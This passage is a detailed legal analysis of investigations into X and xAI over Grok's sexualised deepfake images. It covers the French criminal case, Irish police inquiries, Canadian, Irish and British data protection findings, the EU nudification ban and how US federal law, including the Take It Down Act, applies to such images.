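The ban mostly doesn't cover ordinary users. It prohibits "deployers", the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system, from using one to make such material, but the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Somebody who alters a neighbour's photo at home would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law, as in Britain.

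Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum is slightly higher than under the DSA.

### New rules or enforcement of old ones

Vergnolle questions whether adding another law was the best approach when Europe could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. X's reports left Grok out entirely, and if that was a breach, the Commission could have acted on it without a ban on nudification. Her question has some force because the EU proposed, passed and started applying such a ban while the Commission was still investigating X under a 2022 law.

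Her argument works well for the reply account. Both regulators already had the power to ask why X released a public photo editor without assessing it properly, and if they fined X for that, every large platform would know to study such features before launch. The new British and EU rules add little here.

Platform safety law works less well for standalone Grok and for dedicated nudify apps. Ofcom examined whether it could investigate illegal images from standalone Grok and concluded that Parliament had not given it the power to do so. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large services, so it does not cover small nudification sites. Enforcing the old platform rules more strictly would have changed little for these products, whereas the authorities can enforce a ban on the tools themselves.

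Authorities have yet to show that they will enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools. A day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, but these sites should be the easiest cases because they do little besides nudification. The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

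## Criminal investigations in France and Ireland

Ofcom and the European Commission can fine X, but a criminal case in Paris could also lead to convictions of the people who ran X. In May 2026, French prosecutors asked judges to place Elon Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Irish police have opened more than 240 investigations into people who used Grok.

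### How a case about algorithms came to include Grok

The French case began almost a year before the surge of images. On 12 January 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference, according to the office's July statement (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, complained of unexplained changes to the algorithm and of Musk's personal interventions. The other report came from a cybersecurity director in the public administration, who had noticed a surge of hateful posts after a major change to the algorithm, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

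On 9 July 2025 prosecutors handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie, a national police force with military status. Prosecutors have widened the inquiry several times since.

| First listed | Suspected offences |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Distorting the operation of a data-processing system; fraudulently extracting data from one |
| November 2025 | Complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM; denying crimes against humanity |
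| January 2026 | Distributing sexual deepfakes without consent |
| February 2026 | Running an illegal online platform |
| May 2026 | Collecting personal data unlawfully; processing it without proper security; breaching the secrecy of correspondence |

The first two offences belong to French computer crime law, which lawmakers wrote mainly with hackers in mind. To convict X of the first, prosecutors would have to show that a company can commit a crime by distorting its own system, which is far from clear.

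Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity" in spreading child abuse materials*). Grok later posted that this was wrong. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so prosecutors were already treating the chatbot's output as a possible offence before the surge in sexualised images.

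On 2 January 2026 French ministers reported the images to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal" and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the Digital Services Act. Bothorel and another deputy, Arthur Delaporte, also contacted prosecutors that day. Prosecutors added the matter to their existing file on X, according to the Hungarian news site ma.hu (*Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*). This saved time because investigators were already working on X, but it also made it easier for X to portray the new suspicions as part of an old political dispute.

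### Penalties, and who can face charges

Under France's criminal code, publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, rising to three years and €75,000 if it is published online. The offence applies to content "of a sexual nature" and does not require nudity, so it may cover some of the bikini pictures that the EU's ban on nudification probably does not. Distributing CSAM as an organised group carries up to ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine.

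The maximum fine for companies is five times as high as for individuals, which makes it €375,000 for an online deepfake offence and €2.5 million for organised distribution of CSAM. Both are far below the €120 million that the Commission fined X in December 2025. The prison terms are a more serious threat, but they apply only to individuals.

Users, companies and managers can all commit these offences. Prosecutors suspect the companies and managers of complicity in the CSAM offences, meaning that they knowingly helped somebody else commit them. Proving that they knew will be difficult, since careless moderation alone does not make a company an accomplice.

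The prosecutors' own lists use the word "complicity" only for CSAM, although Hendrix applies it to every suspected offence. They list the deepfake offence without that word, which suggests that prosecutors may treat the companies as publishers of the pictures. This reading is consistent with the fact that the reply account posted the images itself. Prosecutors have not named any users as suspects in this case.

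### The evidence prosecutors have cited

Some of the published evidence concerns X's handling of child sexual abuse material before the surge. According to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026), prosecutors said that X replaced Safer, a tool for detecting such material, with its own system in 2025. Between June and October, X's France-related reports of child exploitation to the US clearinghouse fell by 81.4%.

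A decrease in abuse material on X is unlikely to explain such a large drop in four months. The new system may have missed more of the material than the old one did, or X may have changed what it chose to report. The drop is weak evidence about Grok, though, because such tools mostly look for known files.

Prosecutors allege that Grok let users sexualise pictures of minors and of victims of the 1 January fire in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana. Experts they consulted believed that safeguards could have prevented this, and the later fall in such images supports that view. Prosecutors still have to connect the missing safeguards to what particular managers knew and decided, because failing to prevent harm is not automatically a crime.

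Prosecutors also complained that X had failed to supply basic subscriber details in several hate speech cases. Without such details, investigators may be unable to find the user behind an account.

### The search of X's Paris offices

On 3 February 2026 the cybercrime section searched X's French offices with the gendarmerie's national cyber unit. Europol, the EU's police agency, was present, according to the Parquet de Paris (2026). Europol supports national forces and helps them share information. It has no power to carry out searches itself, though some reports describe a joint raid.

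According to the law firm DDG, investigators were looking for data on content moderation, technical information on X's recommendation algorithms, material about Grok, and internal documents showing who made decisions. The internal documents could matter most for a case against individual managers. Prosecutors have not said what they found, and X's French office may hold few records of decisions that xAI made in the United States.

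The prosecutor's office also announced that it was leaving X and would publish its news on LinkedIn and Instagram.

### The summons and the empty chairs

Prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino to Paris for 20 April and called X employees as witnesses for the same week. They regarded Musk as X's manager in practice and Yaccarino as its manager in law. Yaccarino, however, had left in July 2025, before the surge in Grok images.

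The summons was for an *audition libre*, a voluntary interview in which the person is not under arrest, may stay silent and may leave at any time. Investigators record the answers and can use them later. Prosecutors said the interviews would let the two explain themselves and describe any plans to comply with French law.

Neither attended. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, thought there was no real chance of an arrest like that of Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police detained on arrival in 2024. Uren still would not have advised Musk to go, because he would have faced uncomfortable questions for little benefit.

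Their absence was not an offence, and prosecutors said it did not stop the investigation. On 6 May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which handed the case to independent investigating judges. They asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Judges can do this if there is serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offence. This step is closer to a preliminary charge than to an indictment, and the judges may still drop the case.

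The judges would first summon the suspects. If the suspects stayed away again, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). French courts can also try people in their absence. France would be unlikely to get Musk extradited from the United States, but a warrant could make travel to Europe risky for him.

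French prosecutors had only asked judges to begin formal proceedings against Musk, Yaccarino and X. Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe Into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026) slightly overstates this by reporting that the proceedings had begun.

### Since May

On 29 June the child protection association e-Enfance announced that it had joined the case as a civil party. Under French law, a civil party can see the case file through its lawyer, ask the judges to take investigative steps and claim damages. In *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026), e-Enfance said it had earlier complained to France's media regulator that X had stopped using its CSAM detection system, left reported accounts online and blocked some material only in France.

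Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, called for the judges to place Musk under formal investigation in her book, which is due out on 2 September. Brousse also led the inquiry that resulted in Durov's arrest. The judges had apparently not granted the request when she wrote the book, and there is no confirmed report that they have since.

Musk's lawyers could cite prosecutor Brousse's book about the open case as a sign that she had made up her mind, although the decision now rests with the judges.

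### X's objections

X made its fullest response in July 2025, when the case still concerned only the algorithm and data. It called the investigation "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It also said Bothorel's accusation of foreign interference was completely false and that the investigation undermined its right to due process.

X also objected that the authorities wanted access to its recommendation algorithm and to real-time data about all users' posts. It questioned the motives of the researchers who were to examine the algorithm, and said it had not complied. If X described the demand accurately, its concern about users' privacy was reasonable, since data on every post is far more than investigators need to examine particular offences.

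After the search, X called it "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and denied any wrongdoing. Musk called the search "a political attack". After the judges took over, he wrote that the French authorities were "faker than a chocolate euro", according to AFP's *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (2026).

The accusation of political motivation has some basis, because the case began with a complaint about political content by a deputy from the president's party. French prosecutors also work under the justice minister, although the minister may not instruct them in individual cases. The accusation became weaker in May, when the case went to investigating judges, who are not under the minister's authority.

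X made its detailed arguments before the Grok images existed, so those arguments do not address the images. As Hendrix points out, much of the evidence about the images is public, so it is hard to call that part of the case baseless. X can still argue that no one at the company knowingly committed a crime.

Uren's comparison of X with Telegram is a better argument in X's defence. Telegram was notorious for ignoring the authorities while criminal markets flourished on it, whereas X enforces its rules, if imperfectly. But Grok made the images itself, rather than only carrying what users made, as Telegram did.

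### The suspicion that the scandal was meant to raise X's value

In March 2026 prosecutors confirmed a report in Le Monde that they suspected a financial motive. BNN Bloomberg (2026) quoted their office as saying that the controversy over Grok's deepfakes "may have been deliberately generated" to artificially raise the value of X and xAI. They pointed to the stock market listing planned for June, after xAI's merger with SpaceX, and said that X had been "clearly losing momentum".

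These points establish a possible motive, but prosecutors have published no messages or testimony showing a plan. Musk's promotion of the trend and X's record engagement are consistent with the theory, but equally consistent with Musk finding the pictures funny and X welcoming the traffic. Deliberately causing a scandal over images of children would also have been a reckless way to attract investors, because it was likely to bring investigations and bans.

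The nine groups of offences in the May statement do not include market manipulation, so the theory does not appear to be part of the French case. On 17 March, prosecutors sent information about the theory to the US Justice Department through France's office for international legal cooperation, according to Moho Amer (2026), and contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Musk attacked French officials on X over the report. Neither US agency appears to have said publicly whether it would investigate.

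### The US refusal to help

The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs refused France's separate requests for help with the criminal case in a letter dated 17 April, three days before the interviews, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. One of the requests was to compel interviews with Musk and X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026).

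The letter called the requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". It said France was using criminal law to regulate a public square in a way that conflicted with the First Amendment, the US constitution's protection of free speech.

Paris prosecutors said that they knew of no such letter and that the French constitution guaranteed an independent judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). Musk shared the Journal's article and agreed that "this needs to stop".

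The American argument applies much more strongly to the inquiry into X's algorithm than to the images. How a platform ranks political posts is closely tied to free speech, but the First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of real children. The department refused to help with any of the case, including the part on which French and American law differ least. French judges now have to rely largely on what investigators seized in Paris, what witnesses tell them and what the companies choose to hand over.

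### The Irish police investigations

On 14 January 2026 the Garda Síochána, Ireland's police force, said it had 200 investigations into images made with Grok. By 3 March there were 244, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. This breakdown does not support early accounts that all 200 investigations concerned such material. The small increase over seven weeks fits the drop in public images after X's restrictions, though victims may also report late or not at all.

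Police named three laws under which they might bring charges, including the Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences Act 2020, which prohibits publishing or distributing an intimate image without consent. The act covers pictures of underwear and of what "purports to be" a person's intimate parts, so an AI-made body can count. Offenders face up to seven years in prison if they meant to cause harm. The act does not mention swimwear, and making a picture without sharing it is not an offence under it.

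The Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 covers making, distributing and possessing CSAM, including computer-generated images, but its definition of a visual image centres on explicit sexual activity and the genital or anal region, so a picture of a child in a bikini may fall outside it. The third law, the Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997, covers harassment, which requires persistent behaviour. It therefore applies more readily to someone who repeatedly targets one woman than to someone who asks for a single picture.

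Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, said in January that he would discuss Grok with the attorney general. The police do not appear to have announced any prosecutions from the 244 investigations.

### Why Ireland pursues users and France the company

Irish police were investigating reports of particular images, which lead investigators to the person who requested or shared each one. The French investigation instead began with complaints about how X worked, and prosecutors later added Grok to it.

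Ireland's image offences are suited to prosecuting individuals who publish or possess illegal images, or who harass someone. Irish law can also hold companies criminally liable, but police would have to connect each offence to people with authority in the company. French prosecutors face a similar problem, but they can use offences that concern how a platform operates, and they have a specialised unit that has pursued platform managers before. In Ireland, regulators are examining the companies instead. They include the data protection authority, which opened an inquiry in February.

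A woman who knows which account targeted her may get a result sooner from a case against the user than from the French investigation. But police need account records to identify the user, and 244 cases are few compared with the millions of images Grok posted.

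## Data protection investigations

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people, and it applies to an altered photo whether or not the result is obscene. In June 2026 Canada's privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken Canada's data protection law. Irish and British regulators opened investigations in February, but neither had announced a result by early December.

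### Why privacy law covers the images

The EU's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain has kept a version of it. Both apply to personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including a photo of a recognisable face. An organisation needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent, to process this data. Processing covers almost anything the organisation does with the data, such as copying, altering or publishing it. When Grok changes the clothes in a stranger's selfie, the legal question is whether the company had a lawful basis for using her picture that way.

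The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reasoned that a deepfake is a person's information even if what it shows is untrue, because it appears to be about that specific person. On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities, including those of Canada, Ireland, Britain and Brazil, signed the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). They reminded developers that privacy law applies to image generators, and told them to build in robust safeguards and respond quickly to requests to remove harmful images. The statement is not binding and does not name Grok, and no American authority signed it.

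The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about a person's sex life. In measures on deepfakes from December 2025, quoted in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Italy's data protection authority said that a company needs an ordinary lawful basis to process such data and must also meet one of the GDPR's special conditions.

Data protection law is particularly useful for Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, which may fall outside many criminal laws on intimate images. Such a picture uses the woman's personal data as much as a fully nude one does.

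The rules can still be stricter for more sexual pictures. The Canadian commissioner described sexualised deepfakes as showing people in "sexually explicit situations" and did not say whether a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini would count. But under the commissioner's guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the use, or if the use creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Few women would expect a stranger to have a chatbot change their clothes, so the second condition would usually apply even if the picture is not explicit.

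In spring 2026, Canadian MPs tried to close the same gap in criminal law by amending Bill C-16, a broad criminal justice bill, to cover "nearly nude" images. One supporter wanted to make sure that "a small technicality" did not exclude such images, according to Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes*. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the term was not specific enough. That is a serious objection to a criminal offence, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. The privacy commissioner could act against the companies without defining near-nudity.

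### The Canadian finding

On 15 January 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), Philippe Dufresne, expanded an investigation of X begun in February 2025 and opened a related one into xAI. Both concerned the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal privacy law for businesses. Dufresne asked whether the companies had valid consent to use people's information for sexualised deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would think it appropriate to use that information for an image service that could make such deepfakes. The law applied to the two American companies because they do business in Canada and handle Canadians' data.

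Dufresne relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, including published estimates of how many images Grok had made. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce such a figure for standalone Grok. Dufresne took no position on the total but concluded that the images existed, partly because the companies did not deny it.

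The companies acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent. Dufresne found that they had breached PIPEDA's Principle 4.3, which requires knowledge and consent, and Principle 4.3.4, under which the form of consent depends on how sensitive the information is.

He also found a breach of section 5(3), which limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He weighed four factors from an earlier court case: how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine business need, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the benefits justify the loss of privacy. He accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but not in offering one that could make sexualised deepfakes without consent. In his view, they could have offered a comparable product with strong safeguards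 from the start.

Dufresne conceded that a social network or public chatbot might find it impractical to verify the consent of everyone in a photo. But he wrote that the companies had created this difficulty themselves and, if they could not verify consent, needed safeguards that effectively prevented sexualised images made without it. Other AI developers are in much the same position. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the finding as a warning that developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse of their products.

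Dufresne also thought the companies had responded too slowly, because they took more than ten days to add technical limits after starting their crisis protocol. X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the total. In the privacy assessment it updated in March, the company said the episode showed "the effectiveness of this incident response protocol".

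The companies told Dufresne that on 8 January they had blocked the reply account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January they had extended the block to standalone Grok and the chat function in X. The first block would help explain why the share of revealing images fell around the time of the paywall. But Grok still complied with most of the Reuters reporters' test requests at the end of January, so the second block, if it existed, worked badly.

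Dufresne made five recommendations:

| Recommendation | Deadline | The companies' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the safeguards are shown to be sufficient | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems with new products | Six months | Accepted, though they said they already had such processes |
| Submit independent audits of Grok's safeguards, with statistics | Every year until the problem is resolved | Accepted |
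| Document regular searches for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report on plans for clearer warnings to users and better risk assessments | Three months | Accepted |

The companies disagreed with his conclusions and said their new safeguards made a suspension unwarranted. xAI said it had become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It had also stopped free users from making pictures in standalone Grok's Imagine tab, but they could still make a limited number in the chat tab, despite the subscription requirement that xAI had introduced by March.

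Dufresne classed the matter as well-founded but not resolved, because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. They promised to send him evidence every quarter.

Dufresne can't force the companies to keep that promise. When publishing the finding, he acknowledged that current law gives him no power to issue orders (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). He can't impose fines either, and a binding order would have to come from the Federal Court. The companies could therefore refuse the only recommendation that would have taken the product offline while accepting the other four. Dufresne has called for the power to issue orders and fines, and for a legal duty to assess privacy risks before high-risk activities.

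The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026. None of the promised reports appears to be public, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the companies have done what they agreed to.

### The Irish inquiry

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February that it had opened a "large-scale inquiry" into X's Irish operating company. The commission is X's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU and the wider European Economic Area, so women elsewhere in the EU depend on this inquiry too. It named four articles of the GDPR:

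| Article | What it requires | What it could mean for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Handle data lawfully, fairly and openly, for clear purposes, and use no more than necessary | Was it fair to alter people's photos without telling them? |
| 6 | Have a lawful basis, such as consent | What entitled X to use a photo of someone who had never agreed? |
| 25 | Build data protection into the product and its default settings | Did X include safeguards from the start, and why was editing on for everyone? |
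| 35 | Assess the impact before starting high-risk processing | Did X study the danger before Grok could edit strangers' photos? |

X may find it hardest to show that it complied with Articles 25 and 35. Offering image editing without an opt-out is hard to reconcile with data protection by default. X Corp. also updated its privacy assessment late, which suggests that it did not study Grok Imagine in time. The Irish company may have made a separate assessment, but if so, it isn't public.

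The inquiry covers Grok's functions within X and apparently not the standalone version. Privacy International describes it as an investigation into whether xAI processed data lawfully, but the Data Protection Commission named only X's Irish company. The commission opened a separate inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* gives the maximum fine as 4% of worldwide turnover. That limit, or €20 million if higher, applies to breaches of Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR. For breaches of Articles 25 and 35, the limit is 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher.

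The Data Protection Commission does not appear to have announced a decision. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, published on 4 December 2026, dealt with AI agents and training data and did not mention the Grok images.

### The British investigations

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) opened investigations into X's Irish company and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built safeguards into Grok's design and release. It planned to collect evidence from both companies, analyse their technical design choices and legal bases, and assess how Grok used people's data to make the images.

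The ICO's case includes xAI, so it can cover images from standalone Grok, which Ofcom said the same day it could not investigate. Data protection law applies to a company's use of a photo even if only one user sees the result. *X marks the spot*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, calls the ICO's case "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path" because its legal questions are not new.

However, the case has not moved noticeably faster than Ofcom's. In February the ICO stressed that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. If it finds enough, it will consider the companies' responses before making a final decision. It can order the companies to change their practices and fine each of them up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

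The ICO's investigation of xAI was still under way on 8 October, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO had chosen 11 AI developers, including xAI, to supervise more closely, but paused its supervision of xAI when it opened the formal investigation. The other ten, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The pause has left xAI without such commitments so far.

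### Who controls the data

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. In Canada, X Corp. and xAI argued that the user makes that decision by choosing the photo and writing the request. They added that users do this for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, for which PIPEDA would not require the companies to obtain consent. The argument has some merit, since a company that sells photo-editing software for people's own computers would not normally be responsible under privacy law for every picture its customers alter.

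By contrast, Dufresne pointed out that the companies behind Grok collect the photos and requests under their own privacy policies, and that they built, host and offer the tool as a business. Their purpose is commercial even if a user's is personal.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, had recently rejected a similar defence. An unidentified user had posted an advertisement on a marketplace owned by the company Russmedia that included a woman's photos and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. On 2 December 2025, the court ruled in CJEU (2025) that the marketplace's operator was a controller of the data in the advertisement. A user had placed it, but it reached the public only through the marketplace. The case also concerned joint control by the operator and the user, according to *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights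 agency (FRA), so a user's responsibility does not remove the company's.

*Image rights and false claims* (EU Law Analysis, 2025) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling applies to other kinds of service. The case against the Grok reply account looks stronger than the one against Russmedia, because Grok also made the picture, while Russmedia only published what a user had supplied. The ruling is less helpful against standalone Grok, because its pictures aren't public until the user shares them.

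X and xAI could also each say that the other was the controller, since X runs the site and xAI runs the reply account. The British and Canadian regulators reduced this risk by investigating both companies. In Ireland, X's operating company could argue that the controller was xAI, which is not part of the inquiry. The commission would then have to show that X was at least a joint controller.

### Whether a public post implies consent

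A company could reasonably argue that people who post photos publicly accept that others may make harmless edits to them. Canadian law lets the form of consent vary with the circumstances, and the GDPR sometimes lets a company rely on its legitimate interests instead of consent, if the person's own interests don't outweigh them. Either rule might allow Grok to brighten a street photo that includes a few passers-by.

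Sexualised edits are much harder to defend on this basis. Dufresne noted that people post pictures for unrelated reasons, such as showing friends their holiday, and that the person in a photo may not have posted it. A relative's upload is not evidence that the person pictured agreed to anything.

The GDPR also has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly" made public, but it would not help the companies much, because a woman who posts a photo of herself in a dress has not made public the image Grok generates of her without it.

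## How US federal law applies to the images

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so whether one of Grok's pictures broke federal law depends mostly on what it showed and who published it. The rules are strict about sexual images of children but much narrower for adults, and they probably don't cover most of the bikini pictures. By early December 2026, no federal agency appeared to have brought a case against X or xAI over the images.

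### Altered photos of real children

Federal statutes still call CSAM "child pornography". The U.S. Code defines it as a picture of "sexually explicit conduct" that was made using a real minor, is indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor, or was altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in such conduct. The rule on identifiable minors fits Grok's images best, because users started with photos of real children. Under that rule, prosecutors don't have to show that the child did anything sexual.

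Prosecutors must show that the picture depicts sexually explicit conduct. The U.S. Code defines this as including real and simulated sex acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. Nudity alone does not meet the definition, so an ordinary photo of a toddler in the bath is legal. A picture can meet it without nudity, however, because Congress declared in 1994, in a note to the Code, that "exhibition" was not limited to nudity or to clothes that reveal the outlines of the body underneath.

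The statute does not define "lascivious". Many federal courts use six factors from a 1986 California case, *United States v. Dost*. The factors include whether the picture focuses on the genital area, whether the pose or clothing is inappropriate for the child's age, and whether the picture seems designed to arouse the viewer. They leave a lot to judgement, so two courts could disagree about the same picture.

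A picture of a minor in an erotic position can be illegal even if the child is clothed, so Musk used the wrong test when he said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. *Musk claims Grok made “literally zero” naked child sex images* points out that researchers had found requests for such pictures.

### Invented children and the 2002 ruling

In 1996 Congress banned sexually explicit pictures of anyone who appeared to be a minor, even if no child had taken part. The Supreme Court struck down the part of this ban that covered pictures made without real minors in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. The Court had allowed bans on child pornography mainly because making it harms children, and a picture of an invented child has no such victim. The challengers had not contested the ban on altered photos of identifiable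 children, so the Court did not rule on it, but it noted that such pictures affect real children.

A prosecution over an edited photo of a real girl is therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one over a child Grok invented from a text description. For invented children, prosecutors can use Section 1466A, an obscenity statute that Congress passed in 2003. It covers drawings, cartoons and computer-generated images of minors in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the child exists.

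The main provision of Section 1466A requires the picture to be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, it must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, be patently offensive by community standards and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A picture of an invented child in a bikini would rarely meet that test.

### The Take It Down Act

Adults had less federal protection. A 2022 law lets people sue over intimate images disclosed without their consent, but whether it covers AI-made images is unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) itself made it a crime to publish a "digital forgery". This is an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered from a real photo with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one.

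A picture is intimate if it shows uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or a woman's uncovered nipples, as Padilla explains in *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*. The definition also covers sexually explicit conduct and sexual fluids on a person's body.

| Element of the crime | Adult in the picture | Minor in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly publishing the forgery online | Knowingly publishing the forgery online |
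| Consent | The person did not consent to publication | Not an element |
| Earlier exposure | The person did not voluntarily expose what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting | Not an element |
| Public concern | The picture's content is not a matter of public concern | Not an element |
| Harm or purpose | The publisher intended harm, or publication caused it | The publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
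| Maximum prison term | Two years | Three years |

The Act's criminal provision took effect on 19 May 2025, so it already applied during the surge. The Act's other main part, which requires platforms to remove pictures, took effect months after the surge. Padilla's article wrongly applies that later timing to the whole law.

Since 19 May 2026, a person shown in an intimate picture has been able to send the platform a signed removal request that identifies the picture, states that she did not consent and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to an FTC warning letter (2026).

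A removal request covers only the reported image and identical copies, which is a serious weakness for Grok's victims. If another user asks for much the same edit, Grok makes a new image, and the victim has to find it and send another request.

The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether platforms must remove AI-made pictures. The Act's removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while its criminal section treats "digital forgeries" separately. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the removal duty covers both. This is the better reading, and the FTC says in its letter that intimate images shared without consent can include AI-made ones.

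The duty covers X because X is mainly a forum for what users post. Standalone Grok probably isn't one, since it mostly answers users in private. The Act also covers services that publish or host non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. The FTC could try to apply this provision to the public links on Grok's website that WIRED found in June, but it would have to show that hosting these images was a regular part of the business.

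### Who publishes a picture when Grok replies

The Take It Down Act punishes publishing a picture or threatening to publish it, but not making it. The Act doesn't define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service thought a court might find that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing. On that view, standalone Grok would not be publishing a nude image by returning it to the user who asked for it. The user would then decide whether to publish it, as with an ordinary image editor.

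The Grok reply account posted its pictures itself, which makes it much easier to argue that the company published them.

The Act applies to "any person", which includes corporations under the Communications Act, the law it amends. Ms. Magazine reads the Act more narrowly, as applying only to individuals who post such content, not to platforms. That reasonably describes X's position when the company merely hosts a user's upload.

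xAI would also struggle to use the Act's defence for companies that only provide access or a connection. According to the Congressional Research Service, this defence excludes services that create the content, as well as companies that own or control the system involved in the violation. Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts, does not apply to federal crimes.

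xAI's best defence is the word "knowingly". Prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant was actually aware of what the material was, although courts sometimes accept evidence of "willful blindness", or deliberately avoiding the truth. Grok posted its pictures automatically, and probably no employee had seen most of them.

X left the reply account's image tools open to everyone for eleven days after the companies began investigating, which is good evidence that the companies knew about the problem in general. It is unclear whether this proves they knew about any particular illegal picture, and no court appears to have decided such a case about an automated account.

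The user is easier to prosecute. A user who reposts Grok's picture clearly publishes it, while one who only tags Grok could argue that Grok's account published it. But federal law also punishes people who deliberately cause someone else to carry out a criminal act.

### An adult shown in a bikini

Suppose a user has Grok replace a woman's coat with an ordinary, opaque bikini, and the reply account posts the result. The picture shows none of the uncovered body parts in the definition, so it is probably not a digital forgery. If it isn't, the user, xAI and X have committed no crime under the Take It Down Act, even if the user wanted to humiliate the woman, and the Act does not require X to remove the picture.

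The answer is less clear for more revealing swimwear. Padilla describes Grok dressing women in strings and dental floss, and Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told her that many of the skimpy bikini pictures could be illegal. That is plausible if the material leaves a nipple or part of the pubic area bare. If the bikini is transparent, a court would have to decide whether a body part visible through cloth is "uncovered". Unlike the British and Irish laws on intimate images, the American definition doesn't explicitly deal with underwear.

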